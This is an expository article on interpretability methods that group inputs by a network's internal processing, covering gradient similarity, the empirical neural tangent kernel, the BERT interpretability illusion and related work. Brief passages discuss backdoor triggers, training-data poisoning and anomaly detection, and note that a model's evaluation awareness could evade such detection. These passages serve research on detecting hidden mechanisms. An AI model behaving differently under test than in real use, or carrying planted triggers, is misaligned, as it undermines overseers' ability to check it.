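# Grouping Inputs by How a Neural Network Processes Them: Gradient, Kernel and Influence Methods

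## Why group inputs by the network's own processing

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The trained network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, but the output doesn't show which parts of the network were responsible for it. Interpretability is the field that studies this internal computation. One family of interpretability methods groups inputs by the computation each one triggers in a particular trained network. These methods can separate inputs that look alike to a person and group inputs that have nothing obvious in common.

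Researchers have two main reasons to group inputs by how a network processes them. First, it is hard to describe what one part of a network does over all possible inputs, but it may be easier over a well-chosen subset. Second, a model can produce an acceptable output through a process its developers would not accept, and someone should probably examine those cases.

### The same answer by different routes

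PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs used to test image recognition. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small tag naming the picture's source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models that both recognised horses well in this collection. For each picture, they computed a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the answer. A deep neural network relied on the horse and its rider. An older kind of classifier, based on statistical summaries of image patches, relied mostly on the lower left corner, where the tag sits. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the older model's score for "horse", and adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

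Nobody had planted the tags or, apparently, noticed them. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders, and on aeroplane pictures the padding is mostly plain blue. The network treated this padding as evidence for "aeroplane". An attacker can also plant a shortcut, known as a backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the example of a model that answers "airplane" either because the picture contains wings or because it contains a checkerboard pattern, the backdoor's trigger. They point out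 that a correct label lets people check the answer but not the mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produced it. A checkerboard on a photograph of a real aeroplane would even trigger a correct answer.

Sorting by topic does not help either, since the tagged and untagged pictures all show horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps instead and found four strategies behind the older classifier's answer "horse": a horse with its rider; wooden hurdles and other riding scenery; a tag in an upright picture; and a tag in a wide picture. The last two look like one strategy that the method split because the tag's position differs. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in the picture but not where the computation happens in the network, which is one reason to look for measures that locate the computation.

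Inputs that look different can also share a mechanism. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that 28 neurons in one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B carry out base-10 addition. The model uses this mechanism both for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. A person sorting prompts by subject would probably not group the calendar questions with the arithmetic.

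### Components with several functions

If each part of a network had one job, one neuron would stand for wings and another for the tag, and an observer could see which of them had been active. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations, the numbers the network computes on a given input, to the program's variables. Reverse-engineering a program requires working out what each variable stands for. This is feasible because most memory locations hold one thing at a time, but many neurons do not.

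*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, can be polysemantic too. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. For each head, they read the ten features that the head contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

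That estimate depends on people reading a small sample of features, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed broader patterns uniting a head's features. They checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. They built one set of prompts in which the model should copy a digit from earlier in the text and another in which it should continue a web address, then removed each head in that layer in turn. Removing 10.2 hurt the model's performance most on both sets.

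Digits and web addresses occur in different places, but a single input can involve several of a component's functions. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes an attention head that continues sequences ("First" to "Second"), forms acronyms and copies earlier words. After "the First Limited Corporation," both "Second" and "FLC" are reasonable continuations, so no division of the inputs, however fine, would fully separate sequence continuation from acronym formation.

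Some components do have one main job. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love". When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect remained, averaged over text like the model's training data. They considered this the most complete account of a component in a language model at the time, but it still leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

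A common explanation for why training produces components with mixed functions is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms: polysemanticity is the observation that components have mixed functions, and superposition is one possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which training to minimise the loss favours a neuron with two meanings, without any superposition. Their model has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which determines the correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the correct word with certainty in a quarter of cases and must split its prediction evenly among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or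 about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Some researchers are more optimistic about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Shilov and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to do several things actually do one thing that people have no ready word for.

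### An interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that looking for a common theme in the inputs that most activate a neuron can suggest a different theme for each dataset. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples for the same neuron in the same model began with a date and reported a historical event. In the top examples from novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

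In a wider test, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron, strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of neurons) or were drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

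The result for random directions seems the most damaging. These arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, though nobody expects them to have a function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. They used UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while keeping near neighbours close, to show that the four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's space. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the extreme sentences along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a theme. Annotators' eagerness to find patterns also contributed. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

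The annotation covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, all in the final layer. Some meanings do hold across datasets. For just under 2% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce this for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and for far fewer in all four.

### From groups to contexts

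A group is any set of inputs that some method places together. A context is a group on which a given component performs one function, and whether a group is also a context has to be tested. For example, the song questions that activate neuron 221 form a tidy group, but that is not evidence that the neuron performs any particular function on them.

Much of this research starts from the hope that inputs divide into contexts within which the network is easier to describe. Head 10.2 has no short description over all text, but it may have one over text that calls for copying a digit, and another over web addresses. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways to simplify a network: explain it in detail on a subset of inputs, or roughly on all of them. Each context would be a subset to explain in detail, and together the contexts would cover all the inputs.

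The BERT result shows the danger of letting whoever assembled the datasets decide the groups, so several teams derive them from the network's own activity. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 100 images that most activate one neuron in an image classifier. For each image, it computes how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to that activation, then uses clustering to group images with similar contributions. One neuron's images separated into hairy dogs and mazes, while other neurons had a single theme, such as lines. *PURE* needs the number of groups in advance. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering algorithm that infers the number from the data and can leave doubtful cases out, and it split a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

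Both methods assume that different concepts activate a neuron through different upstream neurons. Like the BERT study, both start with the inputs that activate the neuron most. Dreyer and colleagues judge their groups by how similar the images are as measured by other vision models, so ordinary visual similarity is again the standard of success.

Shilov and colleagues tried something similar across a whole language model. They hoped to recover the model's natural taxonomy of computations, whereas earlier studies had started from human task categories. From ten million prompts, they collected sets of neurons that repeatedly mattered together, then tested on new prompts whether each set was necessary and sufficient for the prediction within certain layers. One set of six neurons, which promotes words that begin with a vowel, passed this test on 20,339 prompts. Of these, 99.7% ended in "an",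 although nobody had specified that category in advance. Overall, the sets accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. The method may miss many sets, but for now some good examples support the hope of dividing all inputs into contexts, and it remains unproven.

### Comparing inputs through the parameters

The same idea extends from one neuron to the whole network. For any input, we can compute how fast the loss (or the output) would change if one parameter moved slightly. The list of these rates for all the parameters is the per-example gradient, which has about eight billion entries for Llama-3.1-8B. If the gradients for two inputs point the same way, any small change in the parameters affects their losses (or outputs) similarly. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network uses the same mechanisms for both.

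A rule that scores the similarity of every pair of inputs is a kernel if the table of scores is positive semidefinite. This means each input can be represented as a vector so that each score is the inner product of two vectors. A researcher can use a kernel to cluster the inputs, plot them with UMAP or find the ones that lie far from all the others. A UMAP plot is only a rough guide, because it can distort the distances between far-apart clusters.

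The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If positive cases are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each positive case.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Grouping inputs by how a network processes them can help answer whether two inputs use the same mechanisms in the network, whether a component does the same thing across a group of inputs, or whether an input is unusual for this model. Papers in this area sometimes move from one of these questions to another without saying so, even though the answers can differ.

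Two inputs can share more or less of a network's machinery. Digit-copying prompts and web addresses both depend on head 10.2, but the head serves a different function in each. A score that measured only how heavily each prompt depends on that head would therefore group them together. To show that a component has the same function across a group, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the component and checking that this harms performance in the same way on every input.

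To judge whether an input is unusual, Keenan and colleagues compare it with a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is believed to use its normal mechanisms. They ask how well those inputs account for the model's behaviour on the new one. An unusual input may be harmless, such as a photograph of something rare. The method can also miss a problem that is common in the trusted set. If a fifth of the trusted horse pictures carried a source tag, recognising a horse by its tag would count as normal for that model. Looking for unusual inputs could also miss evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model trained on thousands of tests might process them quite differently from real requests without any single test looking unusual.

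## Gradient similarity between two inputs

The inner product of two per-example gradients measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output on the other. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019) built a similarity measure from this inner product in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. They had trained networks to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training, the median error had fallen from 18 pixels to 3.5. They explained that a network averages out the label errors of inputs it treats alike, and they needed the measure to identify those inputs.

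### Nudging one output and watching another

Take a trained network whose output is a single number. Write f(x) for the output on input x, and g(x) for the gradient of that output. If we add a small change δ to the parameters, the output changes by about g(x)·δ, the inner product of the two lists. To raise f(x) by a small amount ε with the smallest possible change, we move along the gradient:

δ = ε g(x) / ‖g(x)‖²

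Here ‖g(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. The same change moves the output on another input x′ by about g(x′)·δ, which is ε times

k(x → x′) = g(x)·g(x′) / ‖g(x)‖²

A value of 1 means the output on x′ moves as far as the output on x, while 0 means it does not move, at least for very small changes. Charpiat and colleagues reason that if every attempt to move one output moves the other equally, the network cannot distinguish the two inputs.

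This score is asymmetric because it divides by the length of only one gradient. Two symmetric versions are the plain inner product g(x)·g(x′) and the cosine, which divides the inner product by both lengths and so lies between −1 and 1. Both are kernels. The matrix of inner products between all pairs of inputs in a dataset is the empirical neural tangent kernel, and its eigenvectors can reveal structure that isn't visible in any single pair.

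### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two input numbers and two hidden units, f = relu(x1) + relu(x2), where relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Each unit has a weight for each input number, although the weight from x2 to unit 1 and the weight from x1 to unit 2 are currently 0. With the two output weights, that makes six trainable parameters. There are no biases (trainable constants added to a unit's input), and we take the slope of relu at 0 to be 0. The gradients for three inputs are:

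| Input | Output | x1 to unit 1 | x2 to unit 1 | x1 to unit 2 | x2 to unit 2 | Unit 1 to output | Unit 2 to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C = (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D = (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 for both A and C, but it uses a different unit for each, so their gradients have no non-zero entry in common and their similarity is 0. D uses both units. The inner product of its gradient with A's is 2, and the gradients have lengths √6 and √2, so the cosine is 2/√12, or about 0.58. The cosine between D and C is the same.

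The asymmetric score from A to D is 2/2 = 1, because whatever raises the output on A also raises the output on D by the same amount. The score from D to A is only 2/6, because a step on D spreads the change over both units. This difference fits the fact that D uses everything A uses and more, which the cosine of 0.58 doesn't show.

### How it differs from comparing activations

Charpiat and colleagues rewrite the inner product as a sum over activations. In a network without shared weights, the derivative for the weight from activation i to neuron j is a_i(x), the activation, times s_j(x), the effect on the output of slightly raising neuron j's input. Therefore

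g(x)·g(x′) = Σ_i λ_i(x, x′) a_i(x) a_i(x′), with λ_i(x, x′) = Σ_j s_j(x) s_j(x′)

where j runs over the neurons that receive activation i. (A bias counts as a weight on a constant activation of 1.) An activation adds to the score only if it is non-zero on both inputs and feeds a neuron that matters to the output on both. For A and D, the input number x1 is 1 both times and feeds both units, but only unit 1 affects the output on both inputs, so x1 contributes 1. Unit 1's own activation contributes another 1, which gives the total of 2.

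Comparing activations directly does not weight each neuron by its effect on the output. The perceptual loss, a common measure of image similarity, compares activations from a standard image network and gives each layer a fixed weight. A neuron that is highly active on both images counts in full, even if it has little effect on the layers above for one of them. Charpiat and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of a satellite picture of a residential area. Gradient similarity returned similar areas, while the perceptual loss returned pictures with no clear connection. This is one example, and they say the perceptual loss sometimes does reasonably well. In a more controlled test, on networks trained to reproduce sine waves, the number of inputs that counted as similar to a given input was inversely proportional to the wave's frequency, as expected if the network has to make finer distinctions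 at higher frequencies.

Gradient similarity includes connections that the network could use as well as those it does use, because the factor s_j describes the neuron that receives an activation, not the strength of the connection that carries it. Suppose we add to the example a third unit that outputs 1 on both A and C and has an output weight of 0. The unit has no effect on the output, but the derivative for its output weight is 1 on both inputs, so the cosine of A and C rises from 0 to 1/3. A trainable output bias would have the same effect.

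Effects of this kind can raise the score of every pair at once. Charpiat and colleagues found that the pictures they examined were closer to all other pictures in the second of three training rounds than in the other two. They suspect that training had stopped while the average gradient was not quite zero. So a cosine of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the usual value for unrelated inputs in the same network.

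### What equal gradients guarantee

Charpiat and colleagues prove two theorems about networks that have biases and do not share weights:

- If two inputs have the same output gradient, they have the same output. A cosine of exactly 1 is enough to guarantee this.
- If two inputs have the same output gradient, every useful activation is the same on both. An activation is useful if changing it slightly would change the output.

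The second theorem follows from the derivatives at a single neuron j. The derivative for its bias is s_j, and the derivative for one of its weights is s_j times the incoming activation. Dividing the weight derivative by the bias derivative gives the activation, so two inputs with equal gradients must have equal incoming activations wherever s_j is not 0.

Biases can change the cosine similarity between two gradients. The example network has no biases, and the input (2, 0) has exactly twice the gradient of A, so the cosine is 1 even though the outputs are 2 and 1. An output bias would add an entry of 1 to both gradients, and they would no longer be parallel.

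The converse of the first theorem is false, because A and C have the same output but different gradients. Real pairs also almost never have a cosine of exactly 1. For these pairs, Charpiat and colleagues show that the outputs differ by at most L√(2(1 − cosine)), where L is a constant that depends on the network. Without an estimate of L, we can't use this bound to judge whether a cosine of 0.9 is close enough to 1.

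Most modern networks do share weights. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, and a language model applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word). The gradient for a shared weight is a sum over all the places that use it, so equal gradients imply only that these sums agree. If the two units in the example shared one input weight and one output weight, A and C would have identical gradients and a cosine of 1. The network would then treat "a 1 in the first position" and "a 1 in the second position" as the same.

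Gradients in a convolutional network should be less sensitive to position than heatmaps, which apparently split the tagged horse pictures by the tag's position. This lower sensitivity is often useful for grouping inputs by mechanism. The drawback is that two inputs can score as similar when the same weights serve unrelated functions at different places in a text.

### Output or loss, and which label

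A classifier with d classes has d outputs, so the similarity of two inputs is a d × d matrix of inner products. Charpiat and colleagues normalise this matrix and average its diagonal to get a single number. This is practical for ten classes but not for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. One of their shortcuts is to treat the problem as a choice between one answer and all the others.

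Many researchers use the gradient of the loss instead, because the loss is a single number. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the output gradients. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the weight for each class is its residual, which is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if it is the labelled class, so the label affects the similarity. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a one-layer classifier, the cosine of two loss gradients is the cosine of the residuals times the cosine of the inputs. In a two-class network, the same photograph labelled once "horse" and once "car" gives two loss gradients that point in opposite directions, although the network performs the same computation both times.

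This is a good reason to prefer output gradients to loss gradients for grouping inputs by mechanism. Charpiat and colleagues also prefer output gradients, because they want a measure that does not depend on the training objective. Loss gradients are suited to finding which training examples helped or harmed a prediction.

Computing a loss gradient also requires choosing a label. Hanawa and colleagues use the true label for training examples and the model's own prediction for new inputs. The true label of a new input is often unknown, and a gradient computed with the predicted label at least relates to the answer the model gave. For a language model, the choice is between the actual next token and the token to which the model assigned the highest probability.

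### Why confident predictions cause trouble

If a two-class model's probability for the labelled class rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the size of the residual falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and, other things being equal, the loss gradient becomes a hundred times shorter. As a result, methods that use loss gradients miss the examples a model has learned best. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this a low-loss penalty.

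Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a deliberately easy test. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new handwritten zero as an aeroplane. Without the added zeros, the answer was close to a coin toss, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet no standard method consistently ranked them among the five most influential training examples for a new zero. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the losses on them were typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the losses on the photographs. When Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, the top five were consistently zeros.

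Dividing by the length doesn't remove the noise, however. Suppose a model assigns 99.9% probability to "horse" for each of two pictures, but gives the remaining 0.1% to "donkey" for the first and "cow" for the second. The residuals have a cosine of only 0.5, because half of each one's squared length comes from the choice of runner-up. Label errors also add noise. Charpiat and colleagues point out that the loss gradient left at the end of training mostly reflects label errors that the network could not fit, so it points in random directions.

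The gradient of the predicted class's raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, avoids both problems because it doesn't contain the residual. The gradient of the probability doesn't avoid them, because a probability near 1 barely changes when the score changes slightly.

### Normalisation and choice of layers

Hanawa and colleagues compared the inner product and the cosine of loss gradients on six datasets of images, text and tables. For each new input, they checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. On average, it did in 99.6% of cases with the cosine and 70.1% with the inner product. With the inner product, the most similar example was often one of the same few training examples with very long gradients, whatever the new input was.

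The label is already part of the gradient, which makes the 99.6% less impressive. In a harder test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained on those, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class. The cosine scored 75.3%, the inner product 40.3%, and the best method for comparing activations 73.8%. The residuals alone did about as well as chance in this test, so the rest of the gradient does carry information about the input.

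Normalising the whole gradient still lets a few layers dominate it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers of one image network held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. They suggest normalising each layer separately.

Researchers disagree about which layers to use when the full gradient is too large. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argued for the first layer of a language model, the word embeddings. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested different layers by deliberately mislabelling some training examples, removing the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retraining. In Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and accuracy differed by 10–15% between the best layers and the worst, generally the final classification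 layer. In Llama-3.2 1B, though, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

This doesn't settle which layers to use for grouping, because finding bad labels is a different task from finding shared mechanisms. I would give more weight to their finding that scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with each other. Groups based on one part of a network may therefore differ considerably from groups based on another.

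Restricting the gradient to some of the weights can also show how similarly two inputs use one component. If we keep only the three weights attached to unit 1 in the example, the cosine of A and D rises to 0.82, and C has a gradient of zero because it doesn't use that unit. More often, researchers restrict the gradient for practical reasons. *Influcoder* (2026) uses only the gradients of adapters, small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning, and leaves out the embeddings and the output layer as too noisy.

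Even with sensible choices, a high score doesn't show what two inputs share. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether gradient methods, including a plain cosine, traced the resulting behaviour back to those sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

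### Stiffness and local elasticity

Two other teams proposed closely related measures. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured whether a small training step on one example lowers the loss on another, using either the sign of the inner product of the two loss gradients or the cosine between them. In a network trained on 100 classes of images, classes from the same broader category had higher stiffness than average, although the training labels did not include those categories. Stiffness fell towards zero as the networks began to overfit, even between examples of the same class. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured the change in the prediction instead of the loss. They found that a training step mostly affects similar inputs in networks with ReLU units, but not in linear ones. Clustering by this measure separated handwritten 5s from 9s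 with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for clustering the pixels. On pairs of classes from a collection of small colour photographs, its best accuracy was 63%.

### Does the score depend on arbitrary details?

The main objection to gradient similarity is that it depends on the network's exact current weights and on how its designers chose to parameterize it. The example shows both problems. If we change the weight from x1 to unit 2 from 0 to 0.01, the outputs move by at most 0.01, but the cosine of A and D jumps from 0.58 to 0.71. This happens because the new weight, though tiny, switches unit 2 on for A, which changes the gradient abruptly.

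One reply is that a local measure is the right one for predicting the effect of a small training step. For broader claims, researchers can average the similarity over several settings of the weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd average the cosine over checkpoints saved during training, and this version performed best in their test with the handwritten zeros. Researchers can also perturb the weights by larger random amounts and see which inputs' losses rise and fall together.

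Gradient similarity also depends on the choice of parameters, and this problem is harder to dismiss. Suppose a programmer stores unit 1's output weight divided by ten, and the software multiplies it by ten whenever the network runs. The network computes the same function, but the derivative with respect to the stored number is ten times larger, and the cosine similarity of A and D becomes 0.98. The similarity of A and C is still 0, but it becomes 0.41 if the programmer stores the second output weight as its difference from the first.

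Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace such inconsistencies to an unstated choice of metric, the rule for measuring distances between parameter settings. An inner product needs a metric, and people usually assume the simplest one. If we write the metric as a matrix G and convert it along with the parameters, g(x)ᵀG⁻¹g(x′) stays the same. In the example, the stored weight gets an entry of 100 in G, and the inverse of that entry cancels the two factors of ten.

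This makes the score consistent but leaves open which metric to start with, since any positive-definite matrix would do. Charpiat and colleagues mention the natural gradient, which takes its metric from the network's outputs. Influence functions instead weight the parameters by the curvature of the loss. Kristiadi and colleagues also set aside a related problem. If we multiply unit 1's input weights by ten and divide its output weight by ten, the network again computes the same function but sits at a different point in the same parameter space. There, the cosine of A and D under the ordinary metric is 0.99.

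A more practical defence is that training happened in one particular set of parameters and ended at one particular point, so the score describes how this network would respond to further training of the same kind. This claim is narrower than saying two inputs share a mechanism. A finding that two inputs' gradients have no non-zero entries in common also seems more trustworthy than a particular cosine value, because rescaling individual weights can move a cosine from 0.58 to 0.98 but cannot create overlap between such gradients.

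## The empirical neural tangent kernel and its eigenvectors

A thousand inputs make about half a million pairs, which is too many gradient similarities to read one at a time. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix summarise them. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input, and the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues often account for most of the matrix. Some researchers hope that these eigenvectors match features, the properties of inputs that a network has learned to compute with.

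### The kernel over a whole dataset

Take a network with d outputs, such as one score per class, and a dataset of N inputs. Write f_i(x) for output i on input x. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is

K_ij(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f_i(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f_j(x′)/∂θ_μ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ_μ. With a single output, this is the plain inner product g(x)·g(x′). With d outputs, each pair of inputs has a d × d block of scores, so the whole kernel has N²d² entries.

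We have to turn these blocks into an ordinary square matrix before we can compute eigenvectors. The per-class kernel keeps only one output, which leaves an N × N matrix whose eigenvectors give each input one number. The flattened kernel has a row for every combination of input and output, so it is an Nd × Nd matrix whose eigenvectors give each input d numbers. Either version can be computed layerwise, by summing over the weights of only one layer. The layerwise kernels of all the layers add up to the full kernel.

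The small network from the previous section has one output, so its kernel on the inputs A = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 1) is a 3 × 3 matrix:

| | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The two output weights contribute 2 of the 6 in D's corner entry and half of every other entry. The output's derivative with respect to an output weight is the activation that weight multiplies, so this contribution is the inner product of the hidden activations. The same holds for any network with a linear last layer, so the layerwise eNTK for that layer compares only activations.

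### How an eigenvector groups inputs

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The example has three:

| Eigenvalue | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.46 |

Inputs with large entries of the same sign in an eigenvector belong together. All three inputs have the same sign in the top eigenvector, so it describes what they share. The second eigenvector separates A from C, and D's entry is zero because D uses both hidden units equally.

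Each eigenvector also corresponds to a direction in which the parameters can move. This direction is the sum of the inputs' gradients, each weighted by that input's entry in the eigenvector. A small step in this direction changes the outputs in proportion to the eigenvector, and a larger eigenvalue means a larger change for the same length of step. For the second eigenvector, the direction is g(A) − g(C), which strengthens unit 1 and weakens unit 2. The output on A rises, the output on C falls by the same amount, and the output on D does not change.

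The third eigenvector gives A and C the opposite sign from D. Its direction mainly changes the two connections whose weights are currently 0, and changing those affects only D's output. So this grouping mostly reflects connections that the network could use but doesn't, a weakness that comes from the pairwise score.

An input can have a large value on several eigenvectors, so eigenvectors suit inputs that involve several functions at once better than a method that puts each input in exactly one cluster. But eigenvectors are always orthogonal, and overlapping features such as "verb" and "past tense" need not be. When several eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the space they span is equally valid, so only that space is meaningful.

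The groups also depend on the dataset. If we put ten copies of A in the example instead of one, the top eigenvector gives each copy of A about eight times the value it gives C, even though the network hasn't changed. Inferring features from eigenvectors therefore has a problem similar to the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the theme a neuron seemed to have depended on the choice of dataset.

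### What the infinite-width theory proves

The neural tangent kernel comes from a theory of very wide networks, which Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, summarise. Give a network suitable random starting weights and a very small learning rate, and let the width of its layers grow without limit. Its output then becomes a linear function of the parameters, and the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training. If the network trains on inputs X with labels y and squared loss, its average output after training is

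f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

This is kernel regression, a weighted sum of the training labels in which the kernel alone determines the weights. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the predictions of a two-layer network approach those of the kernel method as the width grows.

In this theory, the training error along an eigenvector shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the network in the example would correct errors along the top eigenvector about fourteen times as fast as along the third. Training never changes the output along eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which analyses networks used in particle physics, therefore interprets the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues as learnable features.

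However, a kernel that keeps its initial value can't contain anything the network learned. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the fixed-kernel view deliberately suppresses feature learning, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists representation learning in networks of practical width among what the theory does not fully explain. In such networks, the kernel usually changes a lot during training. Researchers who study features compute the kernel from the final weights. No theorem guarantees that this kernel's eigenvectors match what the network has learned, so the match is an empirical conjecture.

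Tsilivis and Kempe split the infinite-width prediction into one part per eigenvector and, for photographs of cars and aeroplanes, drew how each part responds to each pixel. The fourth part seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges, with fairly similar results across seven architectures. Parts with large eigenvalues also tended to survive small adversarial changes to the image. The distinction between the infinite-width and empirical kernels matters because the architecture and the data determine these features before any training, whereas the empirical kernel can change during training. When Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical kernel of an ordinary convolutional network, it rotated substantially early in training and then slowed down.

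### Modular addition

To test the conjecture, researchers need a network whose features they already know. This condition is hard to meet because interpretability has no formal definition of a feature, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* starts with modular addition, one of the few tasks where the learned algorithm is well understood.

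The first network has one layer of 512 hidden units and learns to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Sums wrap around at 29, so 20 + 15 gives 6. Such networks show grokking, meaning they answer every training example correctly long before they succeed on held-out ones. Once they succeed, they use Fourier features, which are waves such as cos(2πka/29). Each of the 14 frequencies k has a sine and a cosine, which makes 28 waves in a. There are also 28 each in b, a + b and a − b.

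After training, the eigenvalues of the flattened eNTK drop sharply twice, each time at the end of a block of 56. The eigenvectors in the first block match the waves in a and in b, and those in the second match the waves in a + b and a − b. To match eigenvectors to waves one by one, Lin first rotated the eigenvectors within each block in a way suggested by the dataset's symmetries.

The first block is already there before training, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The network receives each number as a list of 28 zeros and a single 1. For the input weights, two examples therefore have a non-zero kernel entry only if they share a or b, and at random initialisation all these entries are roughly equal. A matrix with that much symmetry has waves as eigenvectors whatever the network later learns.

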